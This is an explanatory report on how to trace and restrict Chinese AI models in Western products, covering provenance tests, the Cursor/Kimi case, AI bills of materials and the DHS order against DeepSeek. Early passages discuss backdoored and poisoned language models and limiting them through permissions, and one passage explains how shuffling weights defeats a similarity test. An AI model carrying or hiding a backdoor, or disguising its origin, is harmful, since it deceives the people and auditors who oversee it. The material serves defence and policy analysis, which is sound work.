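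Publishing weights is also risky for a developer that has planted a backdoor, because the developer can't recall the copies. A researcher with a better scanner in 2030 could still find the backdoor in a model from 2025. If the model ran only on the developer's own servers, the developer could quietly replace it before anyone found the backdoor. The risk of being caught probably discourages some sabotage, though nobody can measure how much.

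Even a confirmed backdoor might not show who was responsible. Zingg and colleagues point out that a few poisoned documents in the training data can be enough to create one, and that someone else may have put them on a website the developer collected text from. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. DeepSeek or an American developer could therefore publish a model with a backdoor it knew nothing about.

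Publishing the training data would help investigators, but there is too much of it to check thoroughly. The developer could prove it had used that data by running the training under remote attestation, though Zingg and colleagues say this has so far been practical only for small models and fine-tuning.

Removing one behaviour from a model is also less simple and reliable than fixing a bug in ordinary software, which a programmer can do by changing a few lines. Developers may have to retrain the model, which few of their customers could afford to do themselves.

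The technician can still limit what a backdoor could do, because it can act only through the tools and permissions the firm provides. An agent that can open only one client's folder can't leak the others, whatever is hidden in its weights. If an employee also has to approve each outgoing message, a backdoor could leak the contract only in a message she approved.

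## Finding out which products contain a Chinese model

The technician in Munich knows which model she has to limit because she downloaded it herself. Most people use AI inside a product whose maker may not tell them which model it contains. A company that wants to avoid Chinese models, or just test them more carefully, first has to find out where it uses them.

### Why customers may not know

A company that downloads Qwen's weights for free gets neither the contract nor the invoice that normally come with buying software. It may pay only the American cloud company whose servers it rents. Airbnb and DoorDash, the food delivery company, told congressional investigators that they had never paid a Chinese model developer. As IANS points out, spending figures can therefore be a poor measure of how widely companies use these models.

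Licences don't help customers much either. The MIT licence requires the copyright notice to be included with copies of the model, but a company that runs the model on its own servers gives customers only its answers, so they never see the notice. Moonshot's stricter licence for Kimi K2.5 requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Some newer Chinese licences also require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, according to the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China. Such an agreement would create a record, though it might not be public.

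Further training can also hide where a model came from. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions that DeepSeek's version avoided, and published the result as "R1 1776". Perplexity disclosed that the model was based on R1, but the MIT licence would have let it sell access to the model without mentioning DeepSeek.

Asking a model which model it is is unreliable. A product's hidden instructions can tell the model to use any name, and a model can also learn a wrong name from its training data. After DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, users found that it sometimes called itself ChatGPT.

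### What the House committees found

The two committees published their joint report on 20 November 2026. They began in April by writing to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and added DoorDash in July. All three companies supplied documents and briefed the committees' staff. The committees also reviewed written answers and the companies' internal tests of models, received classified briefings, and consulted American AI developers, who compete with the Chinese ones.

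The committees call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). All three companies' use of Chinese models was already public. Airbnb's chief executive had praised Qwen in October 2025, and a developer had exposed Cursor's use of Kimi in March. The letter to DoorDash cited a social media post by one of its founders, according to Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026). The investigation is therefore more useful for learning how these companies use the models than for finding out how many others do.

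Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the US. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had also approved 25 families of Chinese models and used each one enough to run up a computing bill of $5,000 or more, its cut-off for "non-trivial" use. That threshold is low, since 25 families at $5,000 each would cost only $125,000. The count shows how many models a large company may have to track, but not how much of its work DoorDash uses them for.

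| Statement | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| Qwen handles about 80,000 interactions a day at Airbnb | Airbnb |
| DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families | DoorDash |
| Replacing one of DoorDash's models could take up to six months | DoorDash |
| Cursor's Composer 2 model is based on Kimi | Anysphere's technical report, and the press |
| Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads from the leading site for open models | The committees, from download statistics |
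| Chinese models are widely used in the US and hard to track | The two chairmen's conclusion |
| Chinese AI could become as hard to remove as Huawei's equipment | The two chairmen's conclusion |

The 41% download figure is weak evidence of use in American products. One automated system can download the same model many times, while a company that downloads it once can serve millions of customers. The chairmen's claim that use is hard to track is better supported, because neither payments nor downloads show which products contain a model.

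The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace Chinese equipment in American phone networks, whereas DoorDash's six-month estimate applies to a single model embedded in a larger system. The company said it could switch away from most of its other Chinese models almost immediately. But the chairmen argue that a model is harder to find than a radio on a tower, because companies can copy, alter and rename it, and Cursor's case supports that argument.

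### Replies and criticism

None of the three companies immediately responded to Smalley's request for comment on the report. Shortly before, Airbnb had told Reuters that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models", and that it uses a limited number of Chinese ones through approved American providers (AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). This doesn't contradict the committees' figures, since 80,000 interactions a day could be a small part of the total. Airbnb didn't say whether "overwhelmingly" refers to the number of models, the number of requests or the money spent.

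Chinese industry experts quoted in the state newspaper Global Times had called the inquiry into DoorDash politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The warning about costs is plausible, since the committees found that low prices were a main reason for choosing these models. Bot Mutiny read about the first 20 of the report's 50 pages and found no allegation in them that any of the three companies had broken the law.

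### How Cursor's base model came to light

Anysphere launched Composer 2 in March 2026 as its own coding model, and its announcement didn't mention Kimi. Within hours, a developer who goes by Fynn found the connection to Kimi, according to VentureBeat. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a proxy on his own computer. One of the requests contained the model's internal name in readable text.

BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* reports that the name was "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". "K2p5" stands for K2.5, and "rl" for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. "0317" is probably a date. Fynn's test depended on the label in Anysphere's requests. If Anysphere had called the model "composer-2" there, the test would have revealed nothing about Kimi.

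Cursor soon confirmed the connection. Lee Robinson, its vice president of developer education, said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing that went into the final model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot said that Cursor had used Kimi through the American host Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership, which Cursor's customers couldn't see.

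According to Anysphere's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first continued K2.5's general training on a large collection of data, most of it code, and then used reinforcement learning to train the model to work as a coding agent. If Robinson's figure is right, Anysphere used about three times as much computing as Moonshot had, which would make Composer 2 far more than a renamed copy. But the share of computing doesn't show how much of Kimi's behaviour remains. In the experiments on hidden triggers described earlier, a backdoor survived later safety training.

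The Federal Register, the US government website where agencies publish proposed regulations, also used a Chinese model without attracting much notice at first. Its tool for searching public comments was based on Alibaba's Qwen. The tool disappeared on 16 September 2026, around the time social media posts about it appeared, according to AsiaOne's *US government website used AI search tool from China* (2026). Experts saw little security risk because the comments were already public. But the tool appeared on the site the week after the FBI accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's models, which suggests that the agency had no effective check on where its models came from.

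### Comparing the weights

Investigators can identify a model's origin most reliably if they have its weights and those of the suspected parent. Retraining changes a model's hash, so they instead treat the same part of each model as a long list of numbers, *a* and *b*, and compute the cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Multiplying each number in one list by the number in the same position in the other, then adding up the results, gives *a* · *b*. The length |*a*| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in *a*. Identical lists score 1. Two models that started training from different random numbers usually score close to 0. Lists of a million random numbers centred on zero typically score about 1/√1,000,000, or 0.001.

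Further training lowers the score surprisingly slowly. Suppose it adds a change *d* to the original weights, so that *b* = *a* + *d*, and that *d* is unrelated to *a*. The score is then about

1/√(1 + *r*²), where *r* = |*d*|/|*a*|.

The score is 0.995 if the change is a tenth as long as the original list, and 0.71 if the two are equally long. Even 0.71 is hundreds of times what chance would produce.

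Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this simple test by shuffling the thousands of units in a layer and rearranging the next layer to match. The model still gives the same answers, but its numbers no longer line up with the original's, so the score falls to almost nothing. Better tests therefore match the two models' units before comparing them.

In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Ahmed, Kuditipudi and Liang compared all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair, including those in which one or both models had been fine-tuned. They also developed a test that matches units by how they respond to text, which still works after the units have been shuffled. *AWM* (2025) describes another matching method and reports no mistakes on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs, even though some of the related models had received further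 training on up to 5.5 trillion tokens. Because only 90 unrelated pairs were tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the formula used earlier for clean app sessions.

These methods would probably have linked Composer 2 to Kimi, since *AWM* covers both kinds of training that Anysphere used. But Anysphere hasn't published Composer 2's weights, so only someone it gave access to could run the comparison.

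Cruder comparisons can leave a model's origin in dispute. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had built one of its Pangu models from Qwen, because the weights in the two models varied from layer to layer in very similar patterns. Huawei denied the claim. Models with similar designs may show similar patterns even if they were trained separately, so a similarity score means little without scores from unrelated models to compare it with.

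Weights also can't show whose answers a model was trained on. Comparing weights would match the small models published alongside R1 to Qwen or Llama, but wouldn't reveal that the small models were trained on R1's answers.

### Comparing the answers

A customer who reaches a product only through an app or API has to infer the model from its answers. *LLMmap* (2025), by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, describes a tool that sends carefully chosen questions and compares the replies with those of known models. In more than 95% of tests, eight questions were enough for the tool to identify which of 42 model versions an application was using, even when the application added its own hidden instructions. The tool's accuracy is less certain for models outside that list, which wouldn't have included a newly retrained model such as Composer 2.

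Models also have recognisable writing habits. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a program to tell whether ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek wrote a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But when the researchers trained two different models on the same collection of ChatGPT's answers, they became much harder to tell apart. This is a particular problem for identifying Chinese models, because American developers accuse several Chinese companies of training on their models' answers. A product that writes like Claude could contain a Chinese model that learned from Claude.

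A tester can look for a parent model, rather than an exact match, by giving the product and several candidate models the start of many sentences and recording the next word each one produces. Suppose the product gives the same word as Kimi on 700 of 1,000 prompts, and the same word as the closest unrelated model on 500. The gap of 20 percentage points is about nine times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), which is too large to be due to chance.

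Suppose further training reduces the agreement with Kimi to 530. The gap is then three points, or 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 prompts, the same gap would be about four standard errors. Even then, the product and Kimi might agree without sharing weights, because they learned from similar text.

In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena tried this approach on more than 600 models. Between 90% and 95% of the models it flagged came from the suspected parent, and it found 80% to 90% of the models that came from one. The largest model tested had 4 billion weights, whereas Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion. These results justify asking a supplier questions, but not accusing it of lying.

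The developer of the original model can run a stronger test if it recorded the order of the model's training data. Models tend to retain later material better, so if a product's model shows the same pattern, it probably descends from that training run. Kuditipudi and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two families of open models. In all but six cases, the probability of such a strong match by chance was at most about one in 100 million. Moonshot might be able to test a product this way, but the product's customers couldn't, because they lack the training record.

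Customers can also check a host by comparing its answers with those of their own copy of the model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used this method and found that 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers measurably different from those produced by Meta's weights. The test helps a customer who ordered a specific model, but it can't identify which model a retrained one came from, because retraining is meant to change the answers.

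### Clues from the tokenizer

Developers who train an existing model further often keep its tokenizer, because replacing it would mean retraining the parts of the model that depend on it. Different developers' tokenizers split the same text differently, so one might turn a Chinese phrase into four tokens and another into seven.

Many APIs report how many tokens a request used, because they charge by the token. A tester can send a few hundred unusual strings, such as rare words, rows of emoji and Chinese place names, and subtract the count for a nearly empty request from each result to exclude the tokens in the product's hidden instructions. She can then run the same strings through the tokenizers that developers have published. If Kimi's tokenizer is the only one that gives the same count for every string, the product almost certainly uses it.

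She can also try glitch tokens, pieces of text that are in the tokenizer's vocabulary but hardly ever appeared in the training data. A model asked to repeat one may write something unrelated. Further training can fix this if the new data contains the token, but most data won't.

BestHub reports that Moonshot's staff tested Composer 2's tokenizer and found it identical to Kimi's. The match was good supporting evidence but not proof by itself, because anyone can train a new model with a published tokenizer. A supplier can also hide which tokenizer it uses by charging per request and not reporting token counts.

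Censored answers are a weaker clue. A product that repeats Chinese government positions on Taiwan may contain a Chinese model, but a product that doesn't may contain one too, because somebody could have removed the model's political training, as Hirundo did with Qwen.

### Component lists for AI products

A supplier could tell its customers which models it uses. Software companies already have a format for this, the software bill of materials, which lists the components in a program and their versions. The value of such a list became obvious in December 2021, when researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to keep logs. Companies spent weeks searching for Log4j because they didn't know which of their products contained it.

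The two main formats for such lists now cover AI. CycloneDX added machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX followed in 2024. Both can record which model a developer started from. For the contract tool in the earlier example, a useful list might look like this:

| Entry | What the software firm would declare |
|---|---|
| Main model | ContractHelper 3, with a hash of its weights |
| Made from | Kimi K2.5 by Moonshot AI, with a hash of the download |
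| Changes | Fine-tuning on legal documents |
| Training text from other models | 20,000 summaries written by a Qwen model |
| Other models in the product | A small Llama model that sorts documents |
| Where the models run | A third-party host in Frankfurt |

The 12 recommendations in the House committees' report include an "AI bill of materials" like this and a standard for recording where models come from. A supplier to the US government would have a practical reason to keep such a list, because the order against DeepSeek also covers products built on its models.

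A standard would have to define what belongs on the list. Anysphere's engineers tested their training method on a small Qwen model before using it on Kimi, but none of that Qwen model's weights went into Composer 2, so it probably doesn't belong there. The Qwen summaries in the table are a harder case, since they could pass on some of Qwen's behavior without any of its weights. The list also has to keep up with changes. A product that uses DeepSeek's API can get a new model overnight, and the operator of a service that picks a different host for each request may not know in advance which one it will use.

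The Trump administration is considering a simpler rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their own websites. Reuters' sources, quoted by AsiaOne, said the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the idea, but it was unclear whether it was gaining support. The aim is partly to embarrass companies into choosing other models. Representative Moolenaar, who chairs the select committee on China, welcomed the plan. Some companies already disclose their use of Chinese models when asked. Thomson Reuters, which owns Reuters, said it uses a "substantially retrained" Qwen model within its own infrastructure.

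A disclosure rule works only if each company knows what its suppliers use. Before March 2026, a business that gave its programmers Cursor could have truthfully said it knew of no Chinese model in its tools. A component list has the same weakness, since a supplier can leave something out by mistake or on purpose.

Buyers can make it riskier for the software firm to provide a false list. The employee's company could contractually require the firm to report every change of model and let an independent auditor compare the model's weights with those of the declared parent and other popular models. If the host offers remote attestation that covers the weights, the company could also check that the model answering its requests is the one the auditor examined.

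## Government restrictions and how well they fit the risks

Contracts like these bind only the companies that sign them, whereas a government can ban a product outright. Many governments have restricted DeepSeek since January 2025, but nearly all of them restricted only its use by their own staff and suppliers.

### What the rules forbid

| What the rule forbids | Where | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's apps on government devices | Texas, New York and Virginia, early 2025 | Virginia's order is listed as in force; no known repeal elsewhere |
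| DeepSeek's services in government work | Taiwan, South Korea and Australia, February 2025; Czech Republic, July 2025; US intelligence agencies, December 2025 | No known repeal |
| Any AI built on DeepSeek's models | US Defense Department and its contractors, December 2025; US civilian agencies, July 2026 | In force |
| Use by private companies or the public | Considered in Washington, April 2025 | Not adopted |

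The Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* gave state employees until 12 February 2025 to delete DeepSeek's applications from government devices. It also bars anyone from using them over the state's wireless networks, including visitors on their own phones. Virginia has since changed governors, but Global Trade Alert, a database of trade barriers, lists no revocation date. According to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), bills in Georgia and Kansas proposed to keep other Chinese models off state devices as well. Kansas passed its bill that spring.

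Device bans fit the risk of data transfer well, because the app sends whatever an employee types to DeepSeek, and deleting the app stops the transfer. But Virginia's order covers only applications that DeepSeek developed. If an American firm's contract tool uses DeepSeek's API, the text still reaches DeepSeek in Hangzhou, and the order doesn't seem to forbid the tool. Blocking DeepSeek's addresses on the office network wouldn't stop the transfer either, because the employee's computer contacts only the American firm.

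Other countries wrote broader rules for their own staff. Australia told government bodies to remove all DeepSeek products, with an exception for corporate organisations such as Australia Post and the broadcaster ABC, according to Introl's *DeepSeek Bans Spread Across Governments as Security Concerns Mount*. The Czech ban covers any of DeepSeek's services, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026). It seems not to cover a ministry running the weights on its own server, since the ministry would not be using a DeepSeek service. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers, separately from its data protection regulator's inspection of the public app.

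In December 2025, the US Congress used both narrow and broad wording on DeepSeek in a single defence law. The narrow provision (AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*) requires the intelligence agencies to remove "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from their national security systems. The broad one (AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*) bars the Defense Department from using any AI developed by DeepSeek, and bars contractors from using it to carry out defence contracts. It also covers AI from High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, and from any company in which High-Flyer holds at least 20%. On this wording alone, the CIA could run DeepSeek's weights on a closed server. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, would need a waiver from the defence secretary, who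 can grant one for research, testing, counterterrorism or mission-critical work.

Congress banned only DeepSeek and High-Flyer, but Section 1532 also requires the secretary to consider excluding AI from other companies that pose a risk to national security. The section's definition of these companies covers every AI company based in China, so the secretary could extend the ban to Qwen or Kimi without a new law.

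No government in the table has banned use by the public. Italy came closest with the data protection order described earlier. The Trump administration considered a total ban in April 2025, according to Tech.co's *Trump Announces Restrictions on DeepSeek, Ponders Total US Ban*. In 2026 it came close to putting DeepSeek on a trade blacklist for helping China's military, but the White House held back to avoid raising tensions, according to TechRadar's *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence*. Such a listing mainly stops Americans from selling technology to a company, and would not have stopped them from using DeepSeek's app or downloading its weights.

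### The Homeland Security order

On 24 July 2026 the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they already had. The department published the order on 20 October. Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, dates Mullin's letter to 26 June, but the July date is more reliable because it comes from the signed order printed with the Federal Register notice. Nagle (2026), in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, also places the order in July.

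Mullin used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Act created an interagency council that reviews public and secret information about a supplier and can recommend excluding it. According to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), Homeland Security acts on the recommendation for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for defence agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. The government had rarely used this power before. The first order, in 2025, kept the Swiss security company Acronis out of the intelligence agencies' systems.

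A company named in an order has few ways to fight it, and a legal challenge goes to the federal appeals court in Washington. In September 2026 that court upheld the Defense Department's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain. The judges read the same Act broadly, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. DeepSeek would probably lose there too, given that an American company did.

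Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of the order's text. Agencies must exclude DeepSeek and its affiliates from all new purchases, including approved product lists and online marketplaces. They must also remove DeepSeek's products and any "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", or ask for an exception. Mullin encouraged agencies to monitor outgoing traffic and log anything unusual until they finish. Monitoring could reveal a forgotten copy of the app, but it would not detect a model that runs on an agency's own server and sends no traffic outside the agency.

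An agency that wants an exception must ask within 60 days of the order's issuance and give a "compelling justification", such as the effect on a mission-critical function. CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, then approves or refuses in writing. If the 60 days run from 24 July, the deadline was 22 September, four weeks before the order appeared in the Federal Register. Counting from publication moves the deadline to 19 December. Bot Mutiny found nothing in the notice to settle which date applies. The difference matters if an agency learned only from the October publicity that one of its suppliers uses DeepSeek.

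The Commerce Department, for example, has reason to ask for an exception, because its testers at CAISI need DeepSeek's weights for their evaluations. The defence law expressly provides a waiver for this kind of testing, but CAISI would presumably need to rely on the order's more general exception for national interests.

The order doesn't apply to national security systems, which other rules cover, or to private companies and individuals, as The Korea Times reports in *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The only Chinese developers it names are DeepSeek and its affiliates, so it wouldn't have prevented the Federal Register's website from using Qwen.

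### What the order means for suppliers

Orders under the Act apply to private companies that work for the government. A standard contract clause forbids contractors from supplying an excluded product or using one in performing the contract, according to *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*, a guide by the law firm PilieroMazza written after the Acronis order. Contractors also have to keep checking a government website for new orders.

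The clause doesn't define "use", as an article in the National Law Review notes. If a consultant writing a report for the Department of Agriculture asks DeepSeek's app to shorten a paragraph, that is probably use in performing the contract. It is much less clear whether the clause covers her company's accountants using the app to sort invoices for all its clients.

The phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" raises similar problems. It plainly covers R1 1776, Perplexity's retrained version of R1, but it is unclear whether it covers an American model trained on some of R1's answers. Read literally, it could even cover vLLM, which can use a DeepSeek component for fast arithmetic. Nothing in Mullin's reasons suggests that he was worried about arithmetic code, but a cautious supplier would want written confirmation that it is allowed. A supplier also has to know what its own suppliers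 use, which is hard for the reasons given in the previous section. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, likewise expects third-party products to be the hardest part to track.

### Which risks the order addresses

Mullin cited several risks. Most of them depend on where the model runs.

| Risk cited in the order | DeepSeek's own app or API | The weights on an American server |
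|---|---|---|
| Prompts go to servers in China, where the authorities can obtain them | Yes | No |
| Opening an account gives DeepSeek personal details and may let it fingerprint the device | Yes, for accounts on its app or website | No, though the host may collect data of its own |
| The iPhone app has critical security flaws | Found in early 2025, with no public retest since | No |
| The models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" | Yes | Yes |

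The order is well justified for the app, since both DeepSeek's privacy policy and Chinese law support the concern about data transfer. The NowSecure study's evidence about the iPhone app is weaker because it is old. Johnson notes that some of Mullin's privacy concerns could apply equally to American models. But an agency can sue an American developer in an American court, and the developer has no duty to help Chinese intelligence.

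Only the last row of the table applies to products built on the weights. Malware in the ordinary sense is a poor argument against DeepSeek's current download, because the file format cannot store commands. "Other security vulnerabilities" is a better argument, because in CAISI's 2025 tests attackers could hijack agents based on DeepSeek's models far more easily than agents based on leading American ones.

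That finding would support a rule that any agent in a government office must pass a hijacking test, whoever made the model. The rule would exclude an American model that failed and allow any Chinese model that passed, including a later version of DeepSeek's. Under the order, DeepSeek would remain excluded even with a perfect score unless an official granted an exception or withdrew the order.

However, neither a hijacking test nor today's scanners can rule out a deliberate backdoor. This is the best reason to consider who made a model and who might have wanted to tamper with it, even without a confirmed case. China has an obvious reason to want access to American agencies, and it has more power over a developer in Hangzhou than over one in California. The same reasoning applies equally to Qwen and Kimi, so it doesn't explain why the order covers only DeepSeek.

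Dependence on DeepSeek is a weaker reason to remove a model that already works, because an agency can keep running its downloaded copy while it looks for a replacement. The risk would be greater if the agency relied on the API, or had spent years building software around features that only DeepSeek's models had.

A broad rule might also be easier to enforce when an agency buys a finished product, because the agency can't see whether the supplier sends prompts to DeepSeek's API or runs the weights on American servers. "No DeepSeek" is simple to write into a contract, and nobody has to check afterwards whether the supplier moved from an American host to a cheaper one that forwards requests to China. On the agency's own machines, a rule that covers only DeepSeek's own services is easier to enforce. A firewall can block DeepSeek's servers in an afternoon, but finding every product that contains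 a retrained copy of its model could take months.

### The Kaspersky and Huawei precedents

Supporters of a broad rule can cite two earlier cases in which the US government restricted a product narrowly, then found that this wasn't enough.

In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security gave civilian agencies 30 days to find software from the Russian security company Kaspersky, and 90 days to start removing it. The directive covered Kaspersky's own products but expressly excluded its code in other companies' products. Three months later Congress closed that gap by banning anything Kaspersky had developed "in whole or in part". The company sued and lost. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned sales of its software to anyone in the United States. The supply chain Act that Mullin used grew out of the 2017 directive, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal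 Order Against Acronis AG*.

The Huawei rules go further into private business than the DeepSeek order does. An August 2018 law bars federal agencies from buying Huawei's equipment. Since August 2020, agencies also may not sign contracts with a company that uses the equipment as an important part of any system, even a system unrelated to the government's work.

In both cases officials acted because of the access the product would give, without publicly proving that the company had spied for its government. Antivirus software reads almost every file on a computer, can upload suspicious ones to its maker, and installs updates several times a day. Phone network equipment carries other people's calls and needs regular software updates. A hostile government could have used either company's access whenever it chose.

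DeepSeek's app and API give the company the same kind of access, so the precedents support banning both. The precedents are much less relevant to downloaded weights, because DeepSeek has no continuing access to them. Anything hostile would already have to be in the file and work without further help from DeepSeek.

Britain's experience with Huawei is closer to the problem of checking a model's weights. From 2010, engineers at a centre in Banbury examined Huawei's source code under the supervision of British intelligence. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious defects, which it attributed to poor engineering, and said it could give only limited assurance about the long-term risks. British officials didn't blame the defects on Chinese state interference. So even experts with the source code, a budget and years of cooperation from the company couldn't certify that the equipment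 was safe, and weights are far harder to read than source code.

In July 2020 Britain nevertheless told phone companies to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. It said this was mainly because new American sanctions would force Huawei to change its chip supply, making future equipment harder to vouch for. That argument also concerns later versions of a product, so it is weaker when the buyer can keep an unchanged copy.

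### Objections to the bans

China's Foreign Ministry objected as soon as the Homeland Security order became public. Bot Mutiny, quoting TechCrunch, reports that spokesperson Mao Ning accused the US of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised to protect Chinese companies' interests. The complaint has some merit, because the order's reasons are about what DeepSeek could do or what might happen, and Bot Mutiny's account mentions no case in which an agency's data reached the Chinese state. Global Trade Alert also lists Virginia's ban as harmful to foreign trade.

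A government doesn't normally need proof of wrongdoing to choose another supplier, and it can reasonably protect its own files more carefully than it requires citizens to protect theirs. The Chinese government also has weak grounds to object in principle, since it is removing American technology under its own "Delete America" programme.

Western companies that favour open models have a different objection: they want rules based more on what happens to the data than on who trained the model. NVIDIA made this argument in the summer of 2026 about an AI contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the US government's purchasing. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes Bruce Andrews, NVIDIA's head of external affairs, as writing, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." NVIDIA has a commercial interest,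 since it sells the chips that most people use to run open models.

The GSA accepted part of the argument. In the final clause, which took effect on 19 October, duties pass to a subcontractor only if it handles government data. But the agency kept requirements about a model's origin and foreign control. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, contractors don't have to pass on the foreign-control requirements for a "fully open" model, meaning one whose weights, code and training data are available for inspection. DeepSeek's models get no exception because they are only "open-weight", meaning that their training code and data aren't public.

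The distinction makes some sense, because investigators who have the training data can search it for planted documents. But it favors fully open models somewhat too much, since it is hard to check that data or to confirm that the developer used it.

NVIDIA's principle works well for the risk of data transfer. A model on an American server should face the same privacy rules whoever made it, since the data goes to the same place. The principle doesn't address hidden behaviour in the model, because good data handling won't remove a backdoor.

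A rule could account for both by depending on what the model is allowed to do. Suppose avoiding DeepSeek costs an agency $200,000 a year in higher fees. If the agency's agent can read tax records and send email, and a serious breach would cost $50 million, a ban that lowers the yearly chance of a breach by more than 0.4 percentage points (200,000 ÷ 50,000,000) pays for itself. An official could reasonably believe that the ban does this. But if the model only sorts public comments by subject and could do at most $100,000 in damage, the ban costs twice as much as the harm it could prevent, even if that harm were otherwise certain.

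The Homeland Security order makes no such distinction by default. It forbids using a DeepSeek model to sort public comments unless CISA grants an exception. It doesn't cover a Qwen agent with access to tax records, although the GSA's clause might.
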